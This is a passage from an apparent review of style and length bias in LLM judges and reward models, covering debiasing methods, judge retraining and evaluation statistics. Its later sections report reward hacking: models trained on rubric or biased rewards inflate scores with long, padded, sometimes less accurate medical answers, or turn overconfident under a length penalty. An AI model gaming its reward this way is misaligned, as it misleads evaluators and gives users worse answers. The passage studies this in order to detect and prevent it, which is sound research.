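AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena avoid part of this problem because they estimate quality for each chatbot rather than each answer. If one chatbot is both better and wordier than another, its quality term can account for the difference in quality. The length weight then depends on how verdicts differ between a single chatbot's longer and shorter answers. But if a chatbot writes more when it has more to say, its longer answers will still be its better ones, and the weight will still be too large.

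For individual texts, the problem is worse than a biased estimate. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, prove that comparisons alone contain no information about how to divide a text's apparent quality between substance and style. Let text *i* have quality *θ_i* and a feature *x_i*, such as elaborate wording, for which the judge gives a bonus *c*. The verdicts depend only on the sum *θ_i* + *cx_i*, which stays the same for any number *δ* if:

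$$\theta_i' = \theta_i + \delta x_i, \qquad c' = c - \delta$$

An elaborate text with an apparent quality of 8 might have a true quality of 6 and a bonus of 2 for elaborateness, or a true quality of 7 and a bonus of 1. Both explanations predict the same verdicts. Xu and colleagues confirmed this on 48 sets of comparisons by real judges, where even 26 times as many comparisons did not help tell the two explanations apart.

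Statistical software will still produce a "debiased" score, because such methods usually assume that quality is unrelated to the feature being corrected for. Whether the correction helps depends on whether that assumption is true. Xu and colleagues first tested sets of 30 factual answers in which they had added empty elaboration at random, which made the assumption true by design. With Llama 3.1 8B as the judge, the correction raised the share of the five best answers that reached the top five from 50% to 82%. Four other cheap judges improved by 20 to 27 points, but only one of those gains was clearly more than chance. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 found all five without correction.

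The same method made results worse where length was a sign of quality. On SummEval, a set of machine-written summaries with human scores, longer summaries tended to be better, and the correction lowered the share of top summaries it found from 52% to 43%. In simulations, the correction helped less as the correlation between quality and style grew, and it started to do harm at a correlation between 0.22 and 0.60, depending on the set-up.

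Writing the same content in two styles solves the problem. When a judge compares a terse and an elaborate version of one answer, the quality *θ_i* is the same for both and cancels out, so the verdict depends only on the bonus and on which version the judge sees first. Xu and colleagues found that with such pairs, the estimate of the bonus became steadily more certain as they added data. The method works only if the rewriting leaves the content unchanged.

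A developer who can't produce such pairs can check the correction against a few trusted verdicts and use it only if the corrected scores match those verdicts at least as well as the raw scores do. In Xu and colleagues' tests, no harmful correction passed this check when it used ten or more trusted comparisons, but even with 40, useful corrections passed only 59% of the time.

### Measuring the bias against human grades

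Human grades provide the missing information more directly. If people have graded some of the texts for depth, a developer can estimate how the judge's scores differ from theirs for texts of the same depth. In the example, this recovers the weight of 0.5 instead of 1.1.

*Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* does this with a framework called Bridge. It assumes that every answer has an underlying human score *Z^h* and that the judge's score *Z^l* is a stretched version of it, shifted by features of style *X*:

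$$Z^l = \beta Z^h + \gamma^\top X$$

Here *β* is the stretch and *γ* holds one weight for each feature. After estimating these from human-graded examples, one can solve for the human score by subtracting the style term from the judge's score and dividing by *β*. A weight of zero means the judge and people respond to the feature equally, even if both respond strongly.

Six AI judges all gave longer answers less credit than people did, both on Chatbot Arena and on BigGen Bench, a set of answers that people had rated on a five-point scale. This contradicts the usual view that AI judges favor long answers. On the Arena data, all six also gave bold text more credit than people did. Subtracting a bonus for length from these judges' scores would have moved the scores further from those of the human graders.

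Dubois and colleagues found that removing the effect of length improved agreement with people. The Bridge paper suggests that its result differs because AlpacaEval averages over whole systems, while Bridge analyzes single answers. The regressions also control for different variables. Bridge's model includes features such as creativity and engagement, which the Arena's users valued more than the judges did and which may correlate with length.

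Bridge improved the judges' accuracy and confidence with only 20 to 320 human labels. But most of the improvement came from rescaling the judges' scores, which did not need the style features, so it is weak evidence about polish. The weights are also reliable only if the equation is right. If an important feature is missing from *X*, or the relationship isn't a straight line, the correction can attribute the bias to the wrong feature.

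### Matching people within many groups at once

Listing the right features in advance is hard, and correcting for one can leave errors in another. CaLLM, a method from October 2026, instead searches for groups of comparisons in which the judge's confidence is wrong and corrects them together. *A CaLLM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) bases the method on multicalibration, an idea from research on fairness in prediction.

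Ordinary calibration requires a judge's confidence to be right on average, while multicalibration requires it to be right within each of a collection of groups. In a hypothetical example, a judge is 80% confident in the first answer in each of 100 pairs.

| Pairs | Number | People chose the first answer |
|---|---|---|
| First answer is longer | 50 | 35 (70%) |
| First answer is shorter | 50 | 45 (90%) |
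| All | 100 | 80 (80%) |

The judge's 80% confidence that the first answer is better is correct on average. But it is ten points too high when the first answer is longer and ten points too low when it is shorter, which is what a preference for length would produce. Multicalibration changes the confidence to 70% when the first answer is longer and 90% when it is shorter.

In symbols, let *X* be a question with two answers, *f(X)* the judge's confidence in the first answer, and *Y* the human choice, with 1 for the first answer and 0 for the second. Let *g(X)* be 1 if the pair belongs to group *g* and 0 if it doesn't. The judge is multicalibrated if, for every group *g* and every confidence band *I* (such as 70% to 80%):

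$$\left|\,\mathbb{E}\left[(Y - f(X))\; g(X)\; \mathbf{1}\{f(X)\in I\}\right]\right| \le \alpha\,\tau_g(f)$$

The left side is the average gap between human choices and the judge's confidence for pairs in that group and band. On the right, *α* is the error the developer will tolerate, and *τ_g* adjusts it for the random variation expected in that group.

CaLLM looks for groups of answer pairs using a numerical description of each pair. A language model converts both answers into embeddings, long lists of numbers that represent their meaning and form. The program takes the difference between the two lists, compresses it, and adds the judge's original confidence. It then compares the judge with people on a calibration set. It finds regions of this space where the two diverge, without anyone having to specify that length matters, and adjusts the confidence there.

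The experiments used Muse-Glimmer-30B, an open model from Meta, as the judge on five sets of human preferences and benchmark labels, ranging from 709 to about 74,000 pairs. The table compares the median reduction in error within groups with the largest median reduction among the alternatives, which included the length correction of Dubois and colleagues.

| Groups defined by | CaLLM | Best alternative |
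|---|---|---|
| Order of the answers | 64% | 36% |
| Length | 60% | 22% |
| Whether an answer came from the judge's own model family | 46% | 31% |

Accuracy in predicting the preferred answer also rose, by about 4.6 percentage points on average and from 63% to 69% on the largest set. Adjusting confidence can raise accuracy because a verdict flips when the confidence crosses 50%, such as when it drops from 55% to 45%. No verdict changes in the example above.

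Some of CaLLM's gain in accuracy may come from learning what the graders like rather than from correcting the judge's bias. It uses embeddings of the answers and thousands of labels, while most of the alternatives in the table used no labels. In a separate comparison, CaLLM had lower group errors every time than methods that also learned from labels but applied one correction to all pairs. This supports searching for groups, but it doesn't show how much of the extra accuracy came from discounting style.

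The method can correct only for features that its numerical description captures. An embedding may record that an answer cites many studies without recording whether they exist. CaLLM then can't treat invented references differently from real ones, however many human grades it has. The embedding seems to lose some information even about length, a simple feature. Telling CaLLM directly which answer was longer reduced the remaining error for length by another 32% on average.

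The method also works less well for rare groups, and conflict pairs are often rare. If a calibration set contains only 20 of them, the human preference rate in that group is uncertain by about 20 percentage points in either direction. The method's guarantee also weakens as a group gets smaller. In the experiments, the remaining errors were largest on the smallest set.

Even a perfect result would not rule out a preference for polish, because a judge fitted to human labels also learns the graders' own preference for it. A judge that responds only to length can even pass the test for the length groups, as long as its confidence scores are accurate. To find out whether CaLLM reduced the preference for polish, a developer still has to restyle some texts and run the corrected judge on them, which the paper did not do.

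### Shrinking scores and adding noise

Bias-bounded evaluation limits the effect of style without using human grades. Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026), in *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, first measure how much a judge's scores move when they change the formatting or make some other change that shouldn't matter. They pull all the scores towards a central value and then add random noise, until a guarantee holds:

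$$\Pr\left[\,\lVert M(D) - M(D')\rVert > \tau\,\right] \le \delta$$

*M(D)* is the list of adjusted scores for a batch of texts, and *M(D′)* is the list after a random change of the kind tested. With *τ* at 0.5 and *δ* at 0.01, such a change has at most a 1% chance of moving the scores by more than 0.5 in total. Feuer and colleagues achieved this guarantee with four judges on a chatbot benchmark, and the adjusted rankings had a correlation of 61% to 99% with the original ones.

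The guarantee limits how far scores move, but it doesn't ensure that texts are ranked correctly. Suppose a polished, shallow text has 8 points and a plain, deep one has 6. Moving both scores three quarters of the way towards 6 gives 6.5 and 6. This shrinks the style bias to a quarter of its former size in points, but it shrinks every difference in depth by the same proportion, so the shallow text still scores higher. On SciStyleBench's measures, this step would improve a judge's Style Bias Index without changing its success on conflict pairs. The noise then changes some close verdicts at random, for better or worse.

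A high correlation with the original ranking is therefore ambiguous, because the original ranking contained the bias. The guarantee also covers only the batch of texts the developer tested, and only the kinds of change they tested or changes with no larger effect. The guarantee is more useful for warning about small differences in score than for finding the deeper text.

### Correcting an average

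To decide whether a new chatbot is better than the old one, a developer often needs to know only what share of each one's answers people would accept. The judge's errors on individual answers then matter only through their combined effect on those shares, and a small human-graded sample can be enough to estimate that effect.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* adapts a formula that epidemiologists use for imperfect medical tests. Sensitivity is the share of good answers that the judge accepts, and specificity is the share of bad answers that it rejects, where human graders decide which answers are good. The judge's acceptances consist of good answers it accepts correctly and bad ones it accepts by mistake:

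$$\text{observed rate} = \text{true rate} \times \text{sensitivity} + (1 - \text{true rate}) \times (1 - \text{specificity})$$

Solving for the true rate gives the correction:

$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{observed rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

If a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.6 accepts 70% of a chatbot's answers, the corrected rate is (0.7 + 0.6 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.6 − 1), or 60%. The table shows what happens to 100 answers.

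| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People accept | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| People reject | 16 | 24 | 40 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

The formula recovers the 60 in the last column, but it can't identify the 16 bad answers among the 70 that the judge accepted. If those are mostly shallow, polished answers, they still pass. The correction is therefore suitable for comparing chatbots, but it doesn't help a student who wants to know whether an essay deserved its mark. Bridge and CaLLM, by contrast, can change individual verdicts.

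Averages corrected in this way also need wide error margins. If a developer estimates sensitivity and specificity from 100 good and 100 bad answers, the corrected 60% is uncertain by about 10 points in either direction, even if the judge grades many more answers. Having people grade 200 of the chatbot's own answers, chosen at random, would give a margin of about 7 points without a judge. The formula saves work mainly when a developer can estimate the judge's error rates once and reuse them for many chatbots.

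The margin grows as the judge gets worse, because the formula divides by Youden's *J*, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. In AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, from a group at the National University of Singapore, fourteen models judged feedback on 366 faulty programs by school pupils. They recognised more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. At 0.96 and 0.25, *J* is 0.21, so the correction multiplies any error in the observed rate nearly fivefold.

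AICET still got good results with a regression that estimated each judge's error rates from feedback that five models had written and humans had graded. The largest error in any model's estimated rate was 1.2%, compared with 14.8% for a majority vote among the 14 judges. The grading took about 200 hours. The same kinds of programs and feedback appeared throughout, which favours reusing the error rates.

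### When a more polished system changes the error rates

Reusing a judge's error rates is safe if they depend only on whether an answer is good. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* shows that the correction then stays accurate even if the new chatbot produces far more or far fewer good answers than the old one. Style bias violates this condition because the judge is more likely to mistake a bad answer for a good one if it is well written.

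In the next table, a developer measures the judge's error rates on an old chatbot and reuses them for a new one. People would accept 60% of each chatbot's answers. The new chatbot's bad answers are more polished, and the judge's specificity is 0.4, down from 0.6 for the old one.

| | Old chatbot | New chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 60% | 60% |
| Judge's specificity | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Observed rate | 70% | 78% |
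| Corrected with a specificity of 0.6 | 60% | 76% |
| Corrected with the right specificity | 60% | 60% |

The correction lowers the new chatbot's rate only from 78% to 76%, so nearly all of the error remains. It also makes the comparison between the chatbots worse. The two are equally good, but their observed rates differ by 8 points and their "corrected" rates differ by 16, because the correction divides the difference by *J*, which is 0.5 here.

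Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case in which this reversed a result. He compared Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the raw verdicts of the judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind, and correcting them with shared error rates widened the deficit to 33.0 points. The 95% confidence interval for the corrected estimate ran from −49 to −19, so the analysis strongly supported the wrong conclusion.

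The judge was much better at assessing Qwen's answers (*J* = 0.38) than Gemma's (*J* = 0.09). Fiedler did not investigate whether presentation was the reason. But the correction fails in the same way whatever makes one model's errors harder to spot, and polish is an obvious candidate. The short-story judge may have had a similar problem, since the stories used to calibrate it included none by the newer models.

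Using separate error rates for each model removed the false certainty, but with a *J* near zero the formula's interval ran from −64 to +53 points, too wide to be useful. Fiedler recommends reporting *J* for each model, along with the difference between them and its margin of error, before relying on a corrected comparison. This isn't a complete safeguard, because in mathematics shared error rates produced a clear but false advantage for Qwen even though the two models were almost equal and the difference in *J* could have been chance.

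Another option is to let the judge's error rates vary within a model's answers, as one version of the method in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) does for different regions of the output. A developer worried that the judge favors polish could estimate one specificity for plain answers and another for heavily formatted ones. Each group would then need enough human grades of its own.

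### How many human grades a judge can save

The safest remedy is to have people grade a random sample of answers from every chatbot under test. Prediction-powered inference, the method behind the best-behaved estimates in Fiedler's study, combines such a sample with a large number of verdicts from the judge:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\tilde{s}_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(s_j - \tilde{s}_j)$$

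The first part is the judge's average over *N* answers. The second is the average difference between the human grade *s* and the judge's verdict *s̃* on *n* answers that both have graded. For the polished chatbot in the example, the judge accepts 78% of all answers. If people's acceptance rate in a sample of 200 is 18 percentage points lower than the judge's, the estimate becomes 60%. This correction doesn't require knowing that polish caused the gap or measuring how polished the answers are.

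This removes the bias from the average, but it may save very little human work. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, calculated how much a judge can add. If *ρ* is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human grades, an unlimited supply of verdicts is worth at most this many times the human sample:

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

For the old chatbot, with a specificity of 0.6, *ρ²* is about 0.29, and 200 human grades become as informative as 280. For the polished one, *ρ²* falls to 0.13, and 200 grades become only as informative as about 229. Both figures require a refined version of the formula that gives the judge less weight when it is unreliable. With the simple version above, the estimate for the polished chatbot would be slightly less precise than one from the 200 human grades alone. Style bias therefore makes the judge less useful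 even after the correction has removed its effect on the average.

Dorner and colleagues also prove that if the judge agrees with people no more often than the chatbot answers correctly, *ρ²* can't exceed one half, so the judge can at best double the value of the human grades. This condition tends to hold when an older model judges a newer and better one. In their experiments with GPT-4 as the judge, the gain stayed below a factor of two for all six chatbots. On a test of general knowledge, it exceeded two only when the strongest models of the time judged a much weaker one.

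A high agreement rate doesn't remove the limit. A judge that agrees with people on 85% of answers can still score one chatbot 15 points too high and another 15 points too low. Without a human-graded sample from each, a developer could be sure which was better only if their true scores differed by more than 30 points. In one of Dorner and colleagues' tests, Llama 3 70B got 79% of the answers right and still put the ten best models badly out of order.

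A judge can exceed this limit and cut the number of human grades needed by more than half when checking an answer is much easier than producing it, or when there is enough data to train a specialised judge. Checking whether a report names a particular file, for example, is much easier than writing the report. Deciding whether a fluent argument is also deep may be about as hard as writing it, so a developer who wants an unbiased average for that kind of work should expect to need at least half as many human grades as they would without a judge.

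## Training judges to discount style, and training models on their scores

A developer who can change a judge's weights can try to remove its preference for polish, usually by training it on pairs of texts in which polish doesn't predict which text is better. Any preference that remains matters most when the judge's scores are used to train other models, because training pushes those models towards whatever the judge rewards.

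### How altered pairs change what a judge learns

A reward model normally learns from pairs of answers in which people have chosen the better one. Training lowers this loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(r(x, y^+) - r(x, y^-)\right)$$

Here *r* is the model's score, *x* is the question, *y⁺* is the answer people preferred, *y⁻* is the one they rejected, and *σ* is the logistic function. The loss falls as the gap between the two scores widens. Any feature that is more common in the preferred answers helps widen the gap, whether or not people chose those answers because of that feature.

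In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) found a preference for stylistic features such as lists in the data used to train several popular reward models. When only one of two answers used a list, people chose that answer 65.5% of the time.

Much smaller imbalances can be enough. *From Lists to Emojis* (2024) showed that biased examples making up less than 1% of the training data could give a reward model a strong preference for a format. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) added pairs of answers that were identical except for formatting, with the formatted one labelled as better. Pairs with bold text made up 0.7% of the data and pairs with lists 1.4%. The trained model then chose bold answers 89.0% of the time and lists 92.5%. Such pairs have a strong effect because formatting is the only difference the model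 can learn from.

The same property makes altered pairs useful for correcting the judge. A developer can train the judge to give equal scores to plain and polished versions of the same text. The developer can also polish the worse of two texts and train the judge to prefer the better, plain one.

The second method can easily overcorrect. Suppose a data set has 1,000 pairs in which only one answer uses a list, and the list wins 655 times. A model trained only on which answer has the list would learn a weight of ln(655/345), or +0.64, for lists. Adding 310 altered pairs in which the worse answer has the list brings the weight to zero. Adding 1,000 brings it to ln(655/1,345), or −0.72, so the model penalises lists more than it had rewarded them. A real reward model also uses the content, which changes the exact numbers, but the risk is the same if the losing answer is the polished one in every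 altered pair. Crome, a 2025 method outlined in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025), uses examples of real improvements in quality as well as purely stylistic changes.

### Retraining against twelve biases

*Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest test of altered pairs, covering 12 kinds of bias. Seven concern the writing itself: length, citations, attractive formatting, assertiveness, flattery, emotional tone and concrete-looking detail. The others include answer order, claims about majority opinion, and statements of the writer's gender or race.

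The test for the seven writing biases used pairs of answers that people had already compared. A language model added the feature being tested to the worse answer and removed it from the better one, and a stronger model discarded pairs in which the change seemed to have reversed which answer was better. The main measure is the share of a judge's originally correct verdicts that become wrong after the change. Two existing reward models had almost the same accuracy on the original pairs, 83.1% and 83.0%, but 23.3% of one model's correct verdicts became wrong, compared with 11.4% of the other's.

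To build the training data, Zhou and colleagues kept each question and its preferred answer, and had GPT-4o write new, worse answers. Each new answer contained a subtle error and a conspicuous amount of one feature. GPT-4o then checked that the preferred answer was still better, and the researchers discarded the 11.9% that failed. In one discarded case, the user had written "I want to argue with you". The version with attractive formatting was a useful guide to debating, better than the reply people had originally preferred.

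They trained two types of judge. Judges that write out a verdict first studied examples of GPT-4o's reasoning, and then practised by reinforcement learning, earning a point whenever their verdict matched the label. Reward models learned from a loss that compares the preferred answer with all the worse ones at once:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{e^{s^+/\tau}}{e^{s^+/\tau} + e^{s^-/\tau} + \sum_i e^{\tilde{s}_i/\tau}}$$

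Here *s⁺* is the score of the preferred answer, *s⁻* is the score of the original rejected answer, and each *s̃ᵢ* is the score of an altered answer. The constant *τ* controls how sharply the loss responds to differences between scores. The loss is small only if the preferred answer scores higher than every alternative, including the polished ones.

The table compares this training with ordinary training on unaltered pairs. JudgeBench is a separate test of difficult comparisons.

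| Judge | Training | Accuracy, original pairs | Accuracy, altered pairs | Correct verdicts lost | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, written verdicts | Ordinary | 73.1% | 64.9% | 20.7% | 53.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, written verdicts | Altered pairs | 72.1% | 77.4% | 10.8% | 49.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, reward model | Ordinary | 77.0% | 56.9% | 33.3% | 60.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, reward model | Altered pairs | 75.5% | 80.5% | 12.2% | 58.3% |
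| Llama-3.1-8B, reward model | Ordinary | 79.8% | 60.0% | 31.2% | 60.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reward model | Altered pairs | 77.2% | 83.7% | 9.3% | 56.6% |

The judges lost far fewer correct verdicts, but their accuracy fell by 1.0 to 2.6 points on the original pairs and by 2.6 to 4.0 points on JudgeBench. On two other general tests, accuracy changed by less than a point. Using more altered data lowered accuracy on the general tests further and brought little or no extra benefit. The Qwen reward model's lost verdicts fell only from 12.2% to 11.3% when it trained on four altered answers for each original rejected one, instead of one. When the judge that writes its verdicts trained on equal numbers of altered and ordinary pairs, instead of one altered pair for every four ordinary ones, it lost slightly more correct verdicts (11.9%), and its accuracy on one general test fell from 60.7% to 53.2%.

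All three retrained judges did better on the altered pairs than on the original ones, which may be a sign of over-correction. A judge that ignored the added polish should be about equally accurate on both. But in the tests of writing, the polish is always on the worse answer, so a judge that penalises polish gains an advantage. The rewriting may also have made the better answer easier to recognise, but that explanation looks weaker because Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had no such training, became slightly less accurate, falling from 83.9% to 81.8%. Mirrored pairs, with the polish on the better answer, would settle the question. RM-Bench contains some pairs like this, but Zhou and colleagues report only each judge's overall score, which rose for both reward models and fell for the other judge.

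The judges also trained on the same kinds of bias that the test measured, so their results don't show how they would handle an unfamiliar kind of polish. A comparison with an older data set, OffsetBias, suggests that the benefit may not carry over well. The worse answers in OffsetBias have errors and a general superficial appeal, but the data set doesn't target the 12 biases one by one. With the same loss function, OffsetBias reduced the Qwen reward model's lost verdicts from 33.3% to 29.6%, while the targeted pairs reduced them to 14.4%. The bias detector of Yang and colleagues was similarly weak on features it had not trained on.

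### When people like the feature too

The labels in these tests are correct only if the added feature deserves no credit. Bharadwaj and colleagues instead had people judge pairs of answers that differed mainly in length, list structure, jargon, flattery or vagueness. They made the pairs using the double rewriting proposed by Reber and colleagues, and collected three human votes on each of 100 pairs per feature. Four reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases on average.

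They then retrained the reward models on pairs in which one of the features had been added to the rejected answer. Disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. Before the retraining, the reward models had chosen lists about as often as people did and flattering answers less often, so training against those features moved them further from the human votes. A developer should therefore measure the direction of each bias before training against it.

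It is unclear whether the retrained models were worse at judging depth when answers contained lists. They were wrong to give an answer less credit for a list that made it easier to use, but they may have moved closer to judging content if people had only liked how the list looked. The votes don't show which happened, because they record only which answer someone preferred.

### Splitting the reward and other corrections

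Another approach leaves the data alone and divides the reward in two. *ODIN* (2024) trains a reward model with two outputs:

$$r = r_{quality} + r_{length}$$

The reward model has two outputs that together predict which answer people preferred. Training pushes one to follow the answer's length and the other, the quality output, not to. The developer then uses only the quality output to train a chatbot. This improved the trade-off between quality and length in the chatbot's answers. However, if the longer answers in the human data really were deeper, the quality output may give too little credit for depth, as happens when a regression subtracts the whole effect of length.

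Length is only one kind of polish. *BA-DPO* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that reward models still favour certain response formats after a correction for length alone.

Two more recent methods deal with formatting directly when a reward model scores a text, without retraining the model. *SteerRM* (2026) compares the model's internal activity on Markdown and plain versions of the same answer, finds the signals that respond to the formatting, and suppresses them during scoring. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) covers five features of style, including paragraph breaks and exclamation marks.

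*Patterning in Practice* keeps the original training pairs but changes how much each one counts, based on its measured effect on the model's errors. This raised accuracy by 14.2 points on RM-Bench's hard pairs, in which the wrong answer has the richer style, while overall accuracy held steady. If the overall figure is an average of the easy, normal and hard pairs, the model must have lost about 14 points across the other two groups combined. A model that relies less on style should lose some accuracy on the easy pairs. The reweighting also made the model worse on some safety questions, and the researchers traced this decline to a small class of training pairs.

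### Why a small bias can come to dominate

Suppose a corrected judge still gives a small bonus for polish:

$$S = D + 0.3P$$

Here *S* is the score, *D* is depth and *P* is polish, and the two qualities are independent. How much the bonus matters depends on how widely the texts vary in each quality. If *σ_D* and *σ_P* are the standard deviations of depth and polish, the correlation between score and depth is:

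$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_D}{\sqrt{\sigma_D^2 + 0.09\,\sigma_P^2}}$$

When a developer picks the text with the highest score, that text beats the average partly through depth and partly through polish. If both qualities are normally distributed, polish supplies this share of the gain:

$$\frac{0.09\,\sigma_P^2}{\sigma_D^2 + 0.09\,\sigma_P^2}$$

The table shows what happens when the developer picks the best-scoring of 16 texts. The last row repeats the second with a smaller bonus.

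| Spread of depth | Spread of polish | Bonus for polish | Correlation with depth | Polish's share of the gain | Gain in score | Gain in depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.96 | 8% | 1.84 | 1.69 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.49 | 76% | 1.82 | 0.43 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0.1 | 0.86 | 26% | 1.03 | 0.76 |

The first two rows use the same judge. A developer who tested it on texts like those in the first row would find a correlation of 0.96. On texts like those in the second row, the winning score is almost as far above average, but the gain in depth is only a quarter as large. Texts can easily become like those in the second row, because adding headings or sounding confident is usually easier than improving an argument. *From Lists to Emojis* gives the same reason for its finding that selection and training both exploit format biases.

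An incomplete correction is still worth making, as the last row shows. The formula squares the bonus, so cutting the bonus to a third of its size reduces polish's contribution to the variation in scores to a ninth.

Training a model on the scores has a similar effect to selection. In a common form of this training, the ideal result is:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{ref}(y \mid x)\; e^{S(x,y)/\beta}$$

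Here *π_ref* gives the probability of answer *y* before training, and *π\** gives its probability afterwards. The constant *β* sets how close the model must stay to its starting point. Answers with high scores become more likely, and a smaller *β* makes the change larger. With the spreads in the second row, average depth rises by 0.25/*β* and average polish by 2.7/*β*, so polish rises nearly 11 times as much.

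In this example, depth still improves, but slowly. It would fall if polish came at its expense, for instance if padding hid the important advice or a confident tone replaced a necessary caveat. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes a similar pattern in practice. When a developer keeps training against a fixed reward model, the score keeps rising, while real quality improves for a time and then often declines.

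### A penalty for length that made answers overconfident

Removing one bias from a reward can push a model towards another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on the scores of a strong reward model, minus a penalty for each token in the answer. Compared with training without the penalty, the strongest penalty shortened the average answer from 204 tokens to 170, but it raised the model's stated confidence from 0.80 to 0.84 and lowered its accuracy on open factual questions from 56% to 41%. The model's confidence also became a poorer guide to whether an answer was right.

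Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the change. Lamparth and colleagues think the model replaced length with confidence, another rewarded feature. Shorter answers may also have given the model less room to work out the facts, which could explain part of the drop in accuracy. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions and the tendency to give in to the user did not clearly change.

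They also tested a published length correction on five reward models. Across all answers, it cut the average correlation between length and reward from 0.32 to 0.04. But when they compared answers to the same question, four of the five models scored shorter ones higher on a chatbot benchmark, and in three the correlation with length was stronger than before the correction. On maths problems, all five scored longer answers higher. The comparison within each question matters more here because a developer selects among answers to the same question.

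*Reward Bias Substitution* proves mathematically that no test on a fixed set of texts can always show whether a correction will remove a bias, move it to another feature or overcorrect. The proof describes models with different starting points. The same correction produces identical test results for these models but leads to different outcomes after training. A fixed test shows how a judge scores the texts in that test, but not which texts a model will learn to write. To find out, a developer has to train or select with the corrected judge and then measure features that the correction did not target.

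Researchers can still only predict how often such shifts happen. Lamparth and colleagues expect length penalties to encourage overconfidence more generally, because caveats add words and reward models tend to favour confident answers. But none of the 30 published works on bias correction they surveyed measured confidence after training, so the evidence for a shift towards overconfidence comes mainly from their own small model.

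### Models trained on rubric scores

Rubrics might seem safer to train on because each point has a stated reason. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on rubric scores in medicine and science. They had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 assess its answers.

When a weak judge awarded the points, a growing share of the model's new points were undeserved. In medicine, all three assessors rejected 39% of the new points early in training and 65% by the end. With a stronger judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

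Even with the stronger judge, the answers got worse in other ways. The assessors preferred the trained model's medical answers on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when they did not. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but conciseness fell by 2.91 and factual correctness by 0.85. The rubrics may explain this, because 90.2% of their weight rewarded an answer for containing something and only 8.6% depended on avoiding faults or being verifiably correct. The trained model's answers became much longer and contained more claims, including more false ones.

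*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested whether length itself was the problem. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical rubrics. An AI judge scored the model's answers against detailed rubrics of the same kind, and also judged how appropriate the answers were using separate criteria written by physicians.

| Reward used in training | Rubric score | Appropriateness |
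|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Sum of points for separate criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| The same, with answers 42% shorter | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 34.9 | 36.7 |

Training a model on the sum of points made its answers four times as long and halved their appropriateness. In reply to "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was that the referral to a doctor should not be buried in text. Shortening the answers hardly helped. Grouping the criteria, and giving a group's points only to answers that met every criterion in it, recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. Within a group, the model could no longer make up for a missed emergency by adding easy advice.

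Before training the model, the researchers could see the problem by editing its answers and checking how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. Developers can run the same check on any judge.

The effect varied by field. In a similar comparison, training on the sum of points lowered appropriateness by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing. The researchers don't know why it rose in writing.

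### What people have checked

AI judges assessed the answers in both rubric studies, although physicians wrote some of the criteria. If those judges share a preference for polish, they may have missed some of the damage. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) includes a small test in which people compared a model trained on rewards written for each prompt with the untrained model. The human majority preferred the trained model in 50.7% of cases and the untrained one in 8.7%, with ties in the rest. A majority of four AI judges preferred the trained model in 63.3% of cases and the untrained one in 13.3%.

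People broadly agreed that the training had helped, which is encouraging. But the annotators weren't experts, and their overall preferences may have included a liking for polish. The comparison also doesn't show whether the answers became longer or more heavily formatted. None of these experiments trained a model on a judge corrected for style and then had people check both the depth of the model's answers and the features that the correction hadn't targeted.

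Until someone does this, developers have to rely on partial warnings. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) graded a model's answers every 20 training steps with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another family, and watched for a widening gap between their scores. That method would miss any preference the two judges share. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) avoids this problem in the laboratory by planting known biases in a judge's scores, so researchers can tell when a model starts to exploit them. With a real judge, nobody has a complete list of the biases to look for.

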